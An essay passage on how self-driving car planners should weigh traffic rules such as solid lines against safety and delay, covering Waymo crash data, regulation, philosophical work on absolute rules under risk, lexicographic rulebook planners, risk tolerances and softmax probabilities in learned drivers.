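
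Waymo's record is powerful evidence for this side. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
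| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, that comes to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. There were 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists.

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must file with the US federal road safety regulator, and they include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Because crash rates differ between districts, Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32 percent of them go unreported to the police. It makes no such correction for the other two rows, so the human crash figures there are, if anything, too low.

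The comparison covers only surface streets, since Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Outside analysts also note that the cars travel only on urban roads that have already been mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and scientific journals have peer-reviewed the method.

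These limits fall far short of explaining a 95 percent reduction. However, head-on crashes are the most relevant to whether a car should ever cross a solid line, and the evidence on them is thin. Among crashes in which an airbag went off, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on collisions against an expected 13, a difference that isn't statistically significant, and 12 intersection collisions against an expected 241. The head-on figure also includes crashes in which the other driver was on the wrong side of the road.

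Waymo's record shows that replacing average drivers with its cars prevents injuries, but not that letting those cars cross solid lines does. Suppose a looser rule about lines added one serious crash to the three. The fleet would still have 93 percent fewer than human drivers, even though the new rule had needlessly put one more person in hospital. A ban could also cause injuries, if a swerve over the line would have avoided one of those three crashes. Somebody who cares only about injuries should therefore compare the same fleet with and without the rule, and in some places the ban will prevent more injuries.

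Strict rules can also do harm by keeping cars that are safer than human drivers off the road. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This counts against a prohibition only if it would delay deployment, but a rule that leaves a car blocking a street for an hour behind a broken-down van could well do so.

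Koopman and Widen object to positive risk balance mainly because it ignores who gets hurt. They imagine that automated cars halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. A city with 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, would then have 50, including 40 pedestrians. Deaths among everybody else would fall from 80 to 10. The balance would be very positive, but many people, not only pedestrians, would object. A separate limit on pedestrian deaths would rule this outcome out. It is hypothetical so far, since pedestrians have gained more from Waymo's cars than most other groups have.

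### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly haven't adopted positive risk balance as their only test. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acts when a vehicle fails a federal standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency hasn't historically considered whether the vehicle reduces harm overall. A car that is much safer than human drivers can therefore still face a recall over one behaviour.

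The United Nations' Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk, to comply with local traffic rules, and to cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, number 2022/1426, also uses the standard of unreasonable risk. It suggests one death per ten million hours of driving as a numerical guide.

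Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This is a harder standard to meet than the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo also uses a model of an alert, sober driver to test how well its software avoids collisions, but it can't easily work out a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

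The British act is also unusually explicit about rule-breaking. It defines a vehicle as travelling "legally" if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. In a planner, that would be a chance constraint, which limits the probability of an infraction, rather than a ban.

### Two skiers and two vans

Moral absolutists hold that some kinds of action are wrong whatever the consequences. Kant thought this about breaking promises, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought it about knowingly punishing the innocent. Philosophers face an older version of this section's problem when they ask how an absolutist should judge an action that only *might* be of a forbidden kind.

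Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. The first forbids an action if there is any chance that it breaks the rule. That rules out nearly everything, because any action might break a promise you have forgotten. For the same reason, a car with an infinite penalty for crossing a solid line won't cross even a plainly broken one. The second forbids an action only when it is certain to break the rule, but almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. The third sets a threshold and forbids an action only when the probability that it breaks the rule is above that limit.

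Smith and Jackson (2006) argue against the threshold in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with an example that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. Your moral theory requires you to shoot anyone who is doing this on purpose and forbids you to shoot anyone who is doing it by accident, but you can't tell which is true of either skier.

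Suppose the theory lets you shoot if the chance that a skier is innocent is below 5 percent, and for each of these two it is 4 percent, independently of the other. Then you ought to shoot the first skier, and you ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784,

or nearly 8 percent, so you mustn't shoot both. The theory requires each shot and prohibits the pair. It gets worse if you are such a good marksman that you could hit both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single action with an 8 percent chance of killing an innocent person, so the theory apparently allows you to kill both skiers as long as you use two bullets.

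A self-driving car could face the same problem. Under the German exception, it may cross a solid line to get around a van that has stopped for more than a moment. Suppose there are two such vans, each with an independent 4 percent chance of being about to pull away, and the car will cross only if the chance that the crossing is illegal is no more than 5 percent. If there is a gap between the vans, the car can pass one, pull in, and then pass the other. If they are parked nose to tail, it has to pass both at once, with about an 8 percent chance that the crossing is illegal. The car therefore stays where it is, even though pulling out once may well be safer than pulling out twice.

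The limit could instead apply to the whole series of actions, but Huemer argues that this would prohibit the entire criminal court system. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. This is a far higher standard of proof than any real court achieves. After 100,000 convictions, the chance that at least one innocent person is in prison is still above 99 percent. If the limit covers only each jury's own record, a jury that has already convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would need stronger evidence the next time, which is the wrong way to decide the second defendant's case.

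Another repair is to require that no individual face more than, say, a 10 percent chance of having their rights violated. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of those cities faces only a 10 percent risk, so under this rule he must destroy a city. A robotaxi company that limited only the risk to each person could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale, because in a big city a very small risk to every pedestrian can add up to several deaths a year.

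### Which replies could a designer use?

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute rules. If breaking a rule for certain counts against an action with finite weight W, then a probability p of breaking it counts with weight p × W. The planner's expected penalty is calculated the same way. This avoids the paradox, and a designer can use it without changes. The drawback is that a long enough delay will justify a crossing. Huemer accepts that a good enough consequence can outweigh any rule, though important rules can be outweighed only in extreme circumstances.

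In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory, even though that theory seems to rule out absolute priorities. Their example of an absolute priority is saving one life rather than preventing any number of mild headaches.

One way to combine the two is to put a ceiling on the total value of the lesser good, so that any number of headaches matters less than a life. A life can still have finite value, and a small chance of saving one can be worth less than preventing a large number of headaches. For the car, the lesser good is time, and the ceiling is again the cap on the penalty for waiting. If that cap is 1 and the penalty for an illegal crossing is 1,000, the car never crosses a line that has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being solid. If the chance is smaller, the car eventually crosses.

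The designer still has to decide what the ceiling covers. Suppose the car meets two long-parked vans, and crossing the line at each has a 0.0009 chance of being illegal, for an expected penalty of 0.9. If each wait has its own ceiling of 1, the car passes both vans. If a single ceiling of 1 covers the whole trip, the car waits, because the expected penalty is 1.8 for passing both vans and 1 for waiting behind both. Passing only one doesn't help, since the wait behind the other can reach the ceiling by itself. The car would have passed either van if it had met only that one, so the problem with the two skiers can return when one ceiling covers the whole trip.

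*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) also allows absolutists to drop continuity, one of the theory's usual axioms. Roughly, continuity implies that even the worst outcome is worth risking for a modest gain if its probability is low enough. Absolutists can deny this for certain trade-offs. Lee-Stronach defends the use of formal models with an argument that would appeal to engineers. When people dislike a model's verdict, they can trace the disagreement to a particular value or axiom, whereas a word like "reasonable" hides it.

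Tarsney defends thresholds and argues that they aren't arbitrary. The defence starts from a principle that is hard to reject: you shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. In the simplest cases, an absolutist who follows this principle must avoid a possibly forbidden action once the chance that it is forbidden reaches 50 percent. This limit is unworkable for cars, since it would let them cross lines that have a 49 percent chance of being solid. Tarsney concedes that 50 percent is far too lax for a judge sentencing a possibly innocent defendant, and leaves room for additional, stricter principles.

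Tarsney's answer to the two-skier case is more useful to a designer. Tarsney judges each choice separately and derives the verdict on the pair from those judgments, so if you ought to take each shot, you ought to take both. Hitting both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices if you could have shot either one alone. If you can only shoot both or neither, it is one choice, and the theory forbids it. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. The car between the two vans has the same problem, since it stays put only when there is no gap. Engineers can accept an odd result in a rare case if they have written down what counts as one decision and tested what follows. But they do need to define that unit, because a limit per frame is very different from a limit per van or per trip.

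Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the assumption behind all these calculations, that a risky action is just a forbidden action multiplied by a probability. He argues that moral rules apply to kinds of intentional action, and that endangering someone is a different kind from killing them, with its own rule. He jokes that a passenger in his car may be more likely to die than a person he fires a few shots at from ten metres, because he is such a bad shot, but on his view only the shooting counts as endangering somebody.

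A car can't use that distinction directly. Tenenbaum accepts a vague boundary for "endangering", but a programmer has to define one precisely. Tenenbaum also requires that you *know* you are shooting at an aggressor before you may shoot. A planner has confidence scores, so a programmer would have to choose a cutoff for what counts as knowledge, which reintroduces the threshold.

Two of Tenenbaum's other ideas do apply to cars. One is that a rule can oblige you to find out. If you don't know whether your dinner guest is a vegetarian, you should ask before serving meat, rather than multiply the probability that they are by how offended they would be. A car that can't tell whether a line is solid could likewise be required to slow down, get a better view or ask a remote assistant before it crosses, even if its estimate is already below the limit. Tenenbaum also suggests that you may stop knowing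 something when the stakes rise. You might count as knowing that your llama doesn't spit when you decide to let a child pet it, but not if llama spit would leave that child in pain for life. A designer could copy this by demanding more evidence where a mistake would be worse, for example by requiring the map and the camera to agree before the car uses the oncoming lane near a bend.

The other idea is that a policy is a different act from each of the acts it contains. Tenenbaum imagines an office worker who brings a dog to work. One unknown colleague has an allergy that would matter only if the two of them got stuck in a lift with the dog. The risk is tiny, so bringing the dog is fine. Then the worker gets a new job operating the lift. Each ride is as safe as before, but riding up and down with the dog all day is no longer fine. Smith and Jackson consider this kind of result a paradox, but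 Tenenbaum thinks it is correct, because a series of acts can be impermissible even if each act in it is permissible.

A robotaxi company is in the same position as the lift operator. The car can judge only whether to pass the van in front of it. Before releasing the software, the company can judge whether 500 cars should pass vans like that every day for a year, and it could reject that policy even if it would have approved each pass individually.

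## If rules have exceptions, can they be ranked instead of priced?

In the blocked-lane simulation by Gerdes and Thornton, the car with hard constraints on both sides of its lane stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, while the car with soft constraints could go around. Human drivers mostly go around too. In cities, they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle.

A finite penalty for crossing a solid line keeps the car from getting stuck, but then a long enough delay can justify any violation. Engineers can avoid both problems by ranking the rules in order of importance. The car then breaks a rule only if that lets it comply better with a more important one. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind the solid line and saving time ranks below it, the car can swerve over the line to miss a child but can't cross it to save an hour.

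Gerdes and Thornton sketch such a ranking, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car must not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It must not hit any other object, unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Obeying traffic law would come last. But they doubt that traffic law belongs in the ranking, because people weigh it against speed and convenience every day, and they suggest treating it as a cost instead.

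### What the law already allows

Some conflicts between a rule and common sense disappear once you read the whole rule. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers from crossing double white lines when the nearer line is solid. But it allows them to cross "if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle", or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour or less. So a self-driving car stuck behind a parked van on an empty British road can go around it without breaking the rule.

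In the United States, each state writes its own traffic code, largely borrowing from a model called the Uniform Vehicle Code. The model requires drivers to stay "as nearly as practicable entirely within a single lane", and Texas uses "practical" instead of "practicable". D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite Leming v. Texas, a 2016 case in which the state's highest criminal court wrote that leaving the lane is no offence if it is "prudent to deviate to some degree" to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of the bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues think a developer can assume the same exception covers pedestrians and other fallen objects.

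Court rulings are a patchy guide, though. They bind only the state that issued them, and few traffic violations ever reach an appeals court. Some rulings are also very literal. A Florida court held that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was reason enough for police to stop a driver.

Exceptions like these should be written into the rule. The programmer replaces "do not cross" with "do not cross unless the vehicle ahead is stationary and the road is clear", and a car that crosses under those conditions hasn't broken the rule. Ranking matters in the remaining cases, where every available trajectory breaks some rule.

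### Breaking a rule to avoid a collision

The defence of necessity covers some of those cases too. Drivers who use it admit that they broke the law but argue that they had no reasonable alternative. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida's standard jury instructions require a real and imminent threat of significant harm, an emergency the driver didn't intentionally cause, no other reasonable way to avoid the harm, and less harm from the offence than from the danger.

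D'Amato and colleagues turn this defence into a principle for software. An ADS should set aside a provision of the traffic code when

- doing so is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision,
- the car has no way to avoid the collision while obeying the code,
- the ADS predicts that obeying would cause more harm, and
- the action doesn't breach the duty of care that the car owes to any other road user.

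Under this principle, any collision counts as harm, however mild, so the car doesn't have to predict injuries. The planner tracks two zones around the car. The first extends to the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, which depends on speed, road surface and who the other road user is. The second, the collision zone, is the car's outline plus a small buffer for sensor error. A collision counts as imminent only if the planner predicts that something will enter the collision zone. If another road user merely comes too close, the car has to restore the gap by legal means.

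For example, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line to go around the pedestrian, then returns to its lane. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. It does this even if a collision with the oncoming car would probably have injured nobody, because it isn't allowed to resolve one person's emergency by endangering someone else. Many people would find that hard to accept, but it means the software doesn't have to compare the importance of different people's injuries.

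When no collision is imminent, the car has to obey every explicit rule. Where the wording leaves room for judgement, the car may favour making progress. If a state lets drivers cross into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstruction, the developer can count a double-parked van as an obstruction and let the car pass when that is reasonably safe. A developer who thinks an explicit rule is pointless should take it up with the regulator. Gerdes co-wrote both this article and the 2016 chapter, but the article is much stricter about traffic law. One reason it gives is that if automated cars reliably obey the traffic code, lawmakers can change how the cars drive by changing the code.

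### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla took the opposite approach to stop signs. Its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a human had to supervise, had a setting that let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to Tesla's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car did this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. It still recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022, after two meetings with the agency, and switched the feature off with a software update.

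Gerdes and Thornton recount that rolling stops were so common among human drivers that Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions, because they kept waiting for everybody else to stop. That didn't spare Tesla a recall, and D'Amato and colleagues' principle wouldn't have justified its rolling stops either, because the car wasn't avoiding a collision. Tesla had in effect ranked a smoother ride above the stop sign whenever the junction looked clear. The recall doesn't show how the agency would treat a car that broke a rule to save someone's life.

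### What a rulebook is

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues set out the standard formal method for ranking rules in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used the method on its cars.

A rule here is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everybody else in the scene. Because the car sometimes has to break a rule, the score should show how badly it does so. If a speed rule scores 0 below 45 kilometres an hour and 1 above it, a car that must speed up to avoid a crash scores 1 whether or not it slows down again afterwards. If the rule instead scores the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner gives a lower score.

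A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. When every rule has its own place in the order, this is a lexicographic order. The highest-ranked rule that two outcomes break to different degrees determines which outcome is better, just as the first differing letter determines which of two words comes first in a dictionary.

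In the simplest example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses, however far over the line it has to go. With this ranking, nobody has to decide how many metres over the line are as bad as a collision.

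The order can also be a pre-order, which lets rules share a rank or leaves their relative rank open. Censi and colleagues show how this works with a car that has four ways of dealing with an obstacle (1 means that the trajectory breaks the rule):

| Trajectory | Gets blocked | Crosses the lane line | Comes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
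| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that not getting blocked ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest, with the line and clearance rules between them in no fixed order. Staying behind is then the worst option, and the longer path over the line is worse than the shorter one. The rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross the line. A regulator could leave that open, and a manufacturer could settle it by ranking one of the two rules above the other. nuTonomy tried both rankings on its test platform, a Renault Zoe. The planned path stayed inside the lane when the line rule ranked higher and crossed the lane boundary when the clearance rule ranked higher.

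This rulebook never lets the car wait behind a stopped van, because it ranks getting blocked as the worst outcome. If the rule against crossing a solid line ranked above the rule against getting blocked, the car would wait as long as the van stayed there. A pure ranking can't treat ten seconds and an hour differently, because only the order of the rules matters. An engineer can get around this by splitting the delay rule in two, with "don't stay blocked for more than five minutes" ranked above the solid-line rule and "don't waste time" ranked below it. The car then waits five minutes and crosses, which may be sensible but is still illegal in places without an exception for stopped vehicles.

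The order of the rules can also hide difficult choices. In another nuTonomy test, the planner's data showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 metres per second and with limited braking, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more gently. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane despite the harder impact.

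Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their cars at the time. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including those against scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They think that, after a public debate, regulators should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability and leave the rest to manufacturers.

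### How a planner finds the best-ranked trajectory

The most literal way to follow a ranking is to solve one optimisation problem per rule. The planner first finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule. It then minimises violation of the next rule without making the top one worse, and so on down the list. Hajieghrary and colleagues note that robots with many joints can do this thousands of times a second, but the robots' problems are simpler. In traffic, each step is a separate nonlinear problem, and the car needs a new answer about every tenth of a second.

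Another method starts with every rule as a hard constraint and relaxes the least important rules first. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) groups rules of equal importance into classes. If no trajectory satisfies every rule, the planner relaxes the least important class and tries again. If that fails, it restores that class and relaxes the next one up, then relaxes both, before relaxing any class above them. With three classes there are eight combinations to try, and with ten there could be 1,024.

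Within a class, the trajectory with the least severe worst violation wins. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, three trajectories lead past an obstacle, and lane keeping and the speed limit share a class ranked below collision avoidance. One trajectory collides, so it loses to the other two. Their worst violation scores in the shared class are 0.35 and 0.4, so the one with 0.35 wins.

Ranked rules can leave a car stuck, just as a hard constraint can, if the car can't see far enough ahead. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the same group simulated a car approaching a parked vehicle that took up part of its lane, with another vehicle moving in the next lane. A planner that knew everybody's movements in advance slowed below the minimum speed and got past without breaking any other rule. A planner with the same ranked rules that could see only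 20 metres ahead stopped behind the parked vehicle, because lane keeping ranked above the minimum speed. It got past only after the group moved the parked vehicle slightly to the side.

A third approach converts the ranking into a single number. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, reward the planner for each rule it obeys, and each rule is worth more than all the rules below it combined. With N rules, obeying rule i earns

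a^(N − i + 1), where a is greater than 2.

They set a to 2.01. With three rules, the rewards are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so a trajectory that obeys only the top rule earns more than one that obeys only the other two (8.12 against 6.05). A small extra term, the average margin by which a trajectory obeys or breaks the rules, ranks trajectories that obey the same rules. It is always too small to change the order of trajectories that obey different rules.

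The planner then needs only two searches per cycle, however many rules there are. The first tries 7,776 rough trajectories, which combine speeding up or slowing down with steering left, right or straight ahead, and picks the one with the highest reward. The second uses an optimiser to refine that trajectory. In simulation, with six rules on an open road, planning took about 0.09 seconds on average and never more than 0.1. With a stop sign added as a seventh rule, the longest cycle took 0.133 seconds.

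Veer and colleagues rank avoiding collisions first, staying inside the solid line second, staying inside the dashed line third, and keeping a minimum speed near the bottom. When a stationary car blocked the lane and the self-driving car couldn't stop in time, it changed lanes across the dashed line. When another vehicle occupied that lane, it crossed the solid line onto the shoulder. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped in its lane, as a ban on crossing the lines would have required. When the stationary car left enough room, the self-driving car drove past without breaking any rule.

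But their reward keeps the strict order only between pass and fail. When two trajectories break the same rules, it ranks them by their average margin across all the rules. If a collision is unavoidable, keeping closer to the speed limit could therefore offset driving a little deeper into the other car's safety zone. A designer could choose a different tie-breaker. The optimiser also requires a smooth function, so the real planner replaces the jump between fail and pass with a steep curve. A trajectory right at the limit of the top rule gets about half of the 8.12, so a trajectory that narrowly fails that rule can score higher than one that narrowly passes.

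Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no single score can reproduce a strict ranking over two quantities that vary continuously. If the quantities are collision risk and distance over the line, the score would need a separate stretch of numbers for each level of risk, to hold all the possible distances. There are uncountably many levels of risk, but the number line has room for only countably many separate stretches.

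Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, try to get around this by changing the weights during the search. All the rules count from the start, but with every step the weights of the lower rules shrink relative to those of the higher ones. If the search ran forever, any difference on a higher rule would eventually outweigh all differences on the rules below it. They argue that solving one rule at a time is short-sighted, since the planner may commit to a trajectory that does well on the top rule but prevents it from doing well on the lower ones.

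They tested both methods on recorded traffic from Waymo. The rules, from highest to lowest rank, were to avoid collisions, stay on the correct side of the road, obey the speed limit, arrive on time and keep to the lane. The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenes. In two of the others, the rule-by-rule planner left the road and stopped. They then built 15 variants of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The new method moved into the free lane in 14 variants and the rule-by-rule planner in none. Moving over was the better choice because arriving on time ranked above keeping to the lane, and the new method had the better result in 13 variants. In one of the remaining two, it briefly broke the speed limit, and in the other, the vehicle that cut in pushed it onto the shoulder. The new method's average violation of the collision rule across the 15 variants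 was also higher, at 0.0038 against 0.00006 for the rule-by-rule planner.

The weights may be part of the reason. When the planner stops after 480 steps, each rule weighs only 2.2 times as much as the one below it, so the ranking is still an ordinary weighted sum with rather mild weights. On the same schedule, reaching a ratio of 1,000 would take 10²⁴ steps. But shrinking the lower weights quickly brings back the short-sightedness. In a small test problem, Penlington and colleagues found the best solution from every starting point when they shrank the weights slowly, but from only 2.5 percent of starting points when they shrank them quickly.

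The TORC planner, with its large fixed weights, goes further towards pricing, and Hajieghrary and colleagues call the result a "priority bias" instead of a ranking. To keep the problem small, all the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each time step, so the planner penalizes only the worst violation in the tier. The speed limit and the planned route are in the same tier. As the constraints are written, a car already two metres beyond its allowed distance from the route can exceed the speed limit by two metres per second with no added penalty.

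### A solid line for one in ten million

Nearly all these examples assume that the future is known to the planner. Veer and colleagues leave uncertain predictions to future work, and in Penlington and colleagues' tests the other vehicles replay recorded movements. When the future is known, most trajectories hit nobody, so they tie at zero on the collision rule and the lower-ranked rules determine the choice between them.

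When outcomes are uncertain, the options no longer tie on collision risk. Suppose the car behind the van estimates a collision risk of 1.0 in a million if it waits and 0.9 in a million if it crosses the solid line. Under a strict ranking by collision probability, it must cross to reduce the risk by one in ten million. A fleet that meets 500 such vans a day would cross illegally every time for about 55 years to prevent one collision, assuming the estimates are right.

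The risk estimates may well not be that accurate. Engineers would need roughly 700 million encounters with each option to confirm from road data that crossing is safer by that much. The estimates also change from one cycle to the next, so the car might start to cross, then pull back in because waiting now looks slightly safer.

Two options hardly ever have exactly the same collision probability, so the solid-line rule and the rules below it would almost never affect the car's choice. A car that minimised its collision risk above all else would also probably never drive.

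With the prices used earlier, 100,000 for a crash and 50 for crossing a solid line, the reduction in risk is worth only 0.01, far too little to justify crossing. Safety alone would justify it only if the chance of a crash were at least 500 in a million higher when waiting than when crossing.

### Calling close risks a tie

The usual fix is to add a tolerance. If two trajectories differ by less than a set amount on one rule, the planner treats them as equal on that rule and goes on to the next. With a tolerance of 0.5 in a million on collision risk, waiting and crossing count as equally safe, so the planner applies the rule against crossing the line and the car waits. If a fast lorry behind raises the risk of waiting to 3 in a million, the difference is 2.1 in a million, which exceeds the tolerance, and the car crosses.

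Penlington and colleagues already use a tolerance of 0.001 per rule to compare their results, which produces 117 ties. Xiao and colleagues have the same problem when they use their planner to grade other trajectories. The planner fails any trajectory if it can find one that is even slightly better. This might fail far too many, so they suggest adding a "provisional pass" for close cases.

But a tolerance lets the car trade safety for lower-ranked goals again, up to a limit. If two trajectories are legal and one saves two seconds but adds 0.4 in a million to the collision risk, the car takes the faster one. Ten million choices like that would cause four extra collisions. As with any limit on risk, small increases can also add up within a single manoeuvre if the tolerance resets in every planning cycle.

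Comparing trajectories in pairs can also leave the planner with no best option, because each one loses to another. Suppose the line is broken, so only risk and delay matter. Waiting has a risk of 1.0 in a million, passing slowly 1.3 and passing quickly 1.6. Passing slowly beats waiting because their risks are within the tolerance, which counts as a tie, and passing slowly saves time. Passing quickly beats passing slowly for the same reason. But waiting beats passing quickly, because passing quickly is 0.6 in a million riskier, which is more than the tolerance.

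Engineers can prevent this by measuring the tolerance from the safest option available. The limit is then 1.5, which rules out passing quickly, so the car passes slowly. Now suppose the car could also pull over and park, at a risk of 0.7. The limit falls to 1.2, which rules out passing slowly too, and the car waits in its lane because that takes less time than parking. Adding an option that the car doesn't take has changed its choice. Sorting risks into fixed bands avoids that problem as well, but if one band ends at 1.5, the difference between 1.49 and 1.51, only two in 100 million, decides the choice.

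I would not call any of these fatal.

They affect only close cases, and engineers can test for them. A ranking with tolerances keeps safety separate from convenience, which pricing does not. With prices, avoiding an hour's delay and slightly reducing risk go into the same sum, and together they can justify crossing a solid line. With a ranking, the delay never counts against the line, and a reduction in risk counts only if it exceeds the tolerance. But somebody still has to choose the tolerance, which means deciding how much collision risk a solid line is worth.

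D'Amato and colleagues avoid comparing tiny probabilities by first asking whether a collision is imminent. A one-in-a-million risk behind a parked van is not a predicted collision, so the car stays in its lane and never compares 1.0 with 0.9. A harder case is a lorry approaching fast from behind that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the car if it stays in its lane. Under this principle, the car may cross the line to escape only if the software counts the collision as predicted. The developer therefore also has to choose how probable a collision must be to count.

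## Why do learned drivers leave forbidden actions a small probability?

A learned driver is a driving policy trained on data or by trial and error instead of written by hand. A planner that follows a rulebook scores each trajectory on each rule, but a learned driver often gives each trajectory only a probability. When the car is behind the stopped van, with a solid centre line beside it, a neural network trained this way might give waiting a probability of 99.9 percent and crossing the line 0.1 percent. Engineers would like the probability of crossing to be zero, but the usual ways of building and training the network keep it above zero.

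### A score gap of ten

Most networks that choose between options end with a function called softmax. The network first gives each option a score, which can be any number. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(option i) = e^(score i) / Σ e^(score j)

Since e to any finite power is positive, no option gets a probability of exactly zero. If the only options are waiting and crossing, and waiting scores 10 points higher, crossing has a probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 1 in 22,000. A gap of 13.8 points lowers that to one in a million, and a gap of 20.7 lowers it to one in a billion. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds the result to zero only once the gap passes about 100.

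These small probabilities also add up. Suppose a planner scores one trajectory that waits and 1,000 that cross the line at slightly different places and speeds. Even if waiting scores 10 points higher than each crossing, the crossings together have a probability of about 4 percent.

Some networks output a single trajectory and no probabilities. They often learn by minimising the average squared distance from what human drivers did, and this training can lead them to output a forbidden trajectory. If nine drivers in ten squeeze past the van with their wheels on the line and the tenth swings two metres over it, the trajectory with the smallest average squared error runs 20 centimetres over the line.

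### A ten-millionth of the loss

A network with a softmax output usually learns to imitate people by reducing its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the human driver's action. If the driver waited, and the network gave waiting 99.9 percent and the forbidden crossing 0.1 percent, the loss is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. Eliminating the chance of crossing would reduce the loss in that scene by only that amount. If such scenes make up 1 in 10,000 of the training data, the average loss would fall by about a ten-millionth. A change that reduces the loss by a millionth in every ordinary scene lowers the average about ten times as much, even if crossing stays at 0.1 percent.

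The correction also weakens as the error shrinks. Each example lowers the wrong option's score in proportion to its remaining probability, so the score of an option at 50 percent drops 500 times as much as that of one at 0.1 percent. With a fixed step size, reducing the probability to one in a million takes roughly 1,000 times as many examples as reducing it to one in 1,000.

Engineers can give rare scenes more weight in training. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker Qualcomm and its subsidiaries, gave scenes in which the human driver braked or pulled away from a stop up to 15 times as much weight as others. The network also had to output the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. At traffic lights, its predicted paths for the next three seconds came about 10 percent closer to the human ones on average. But the share of predictions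 that overshot the stop line at a red light fell only from 7.3 to 6.8 percent, and false stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 percent.

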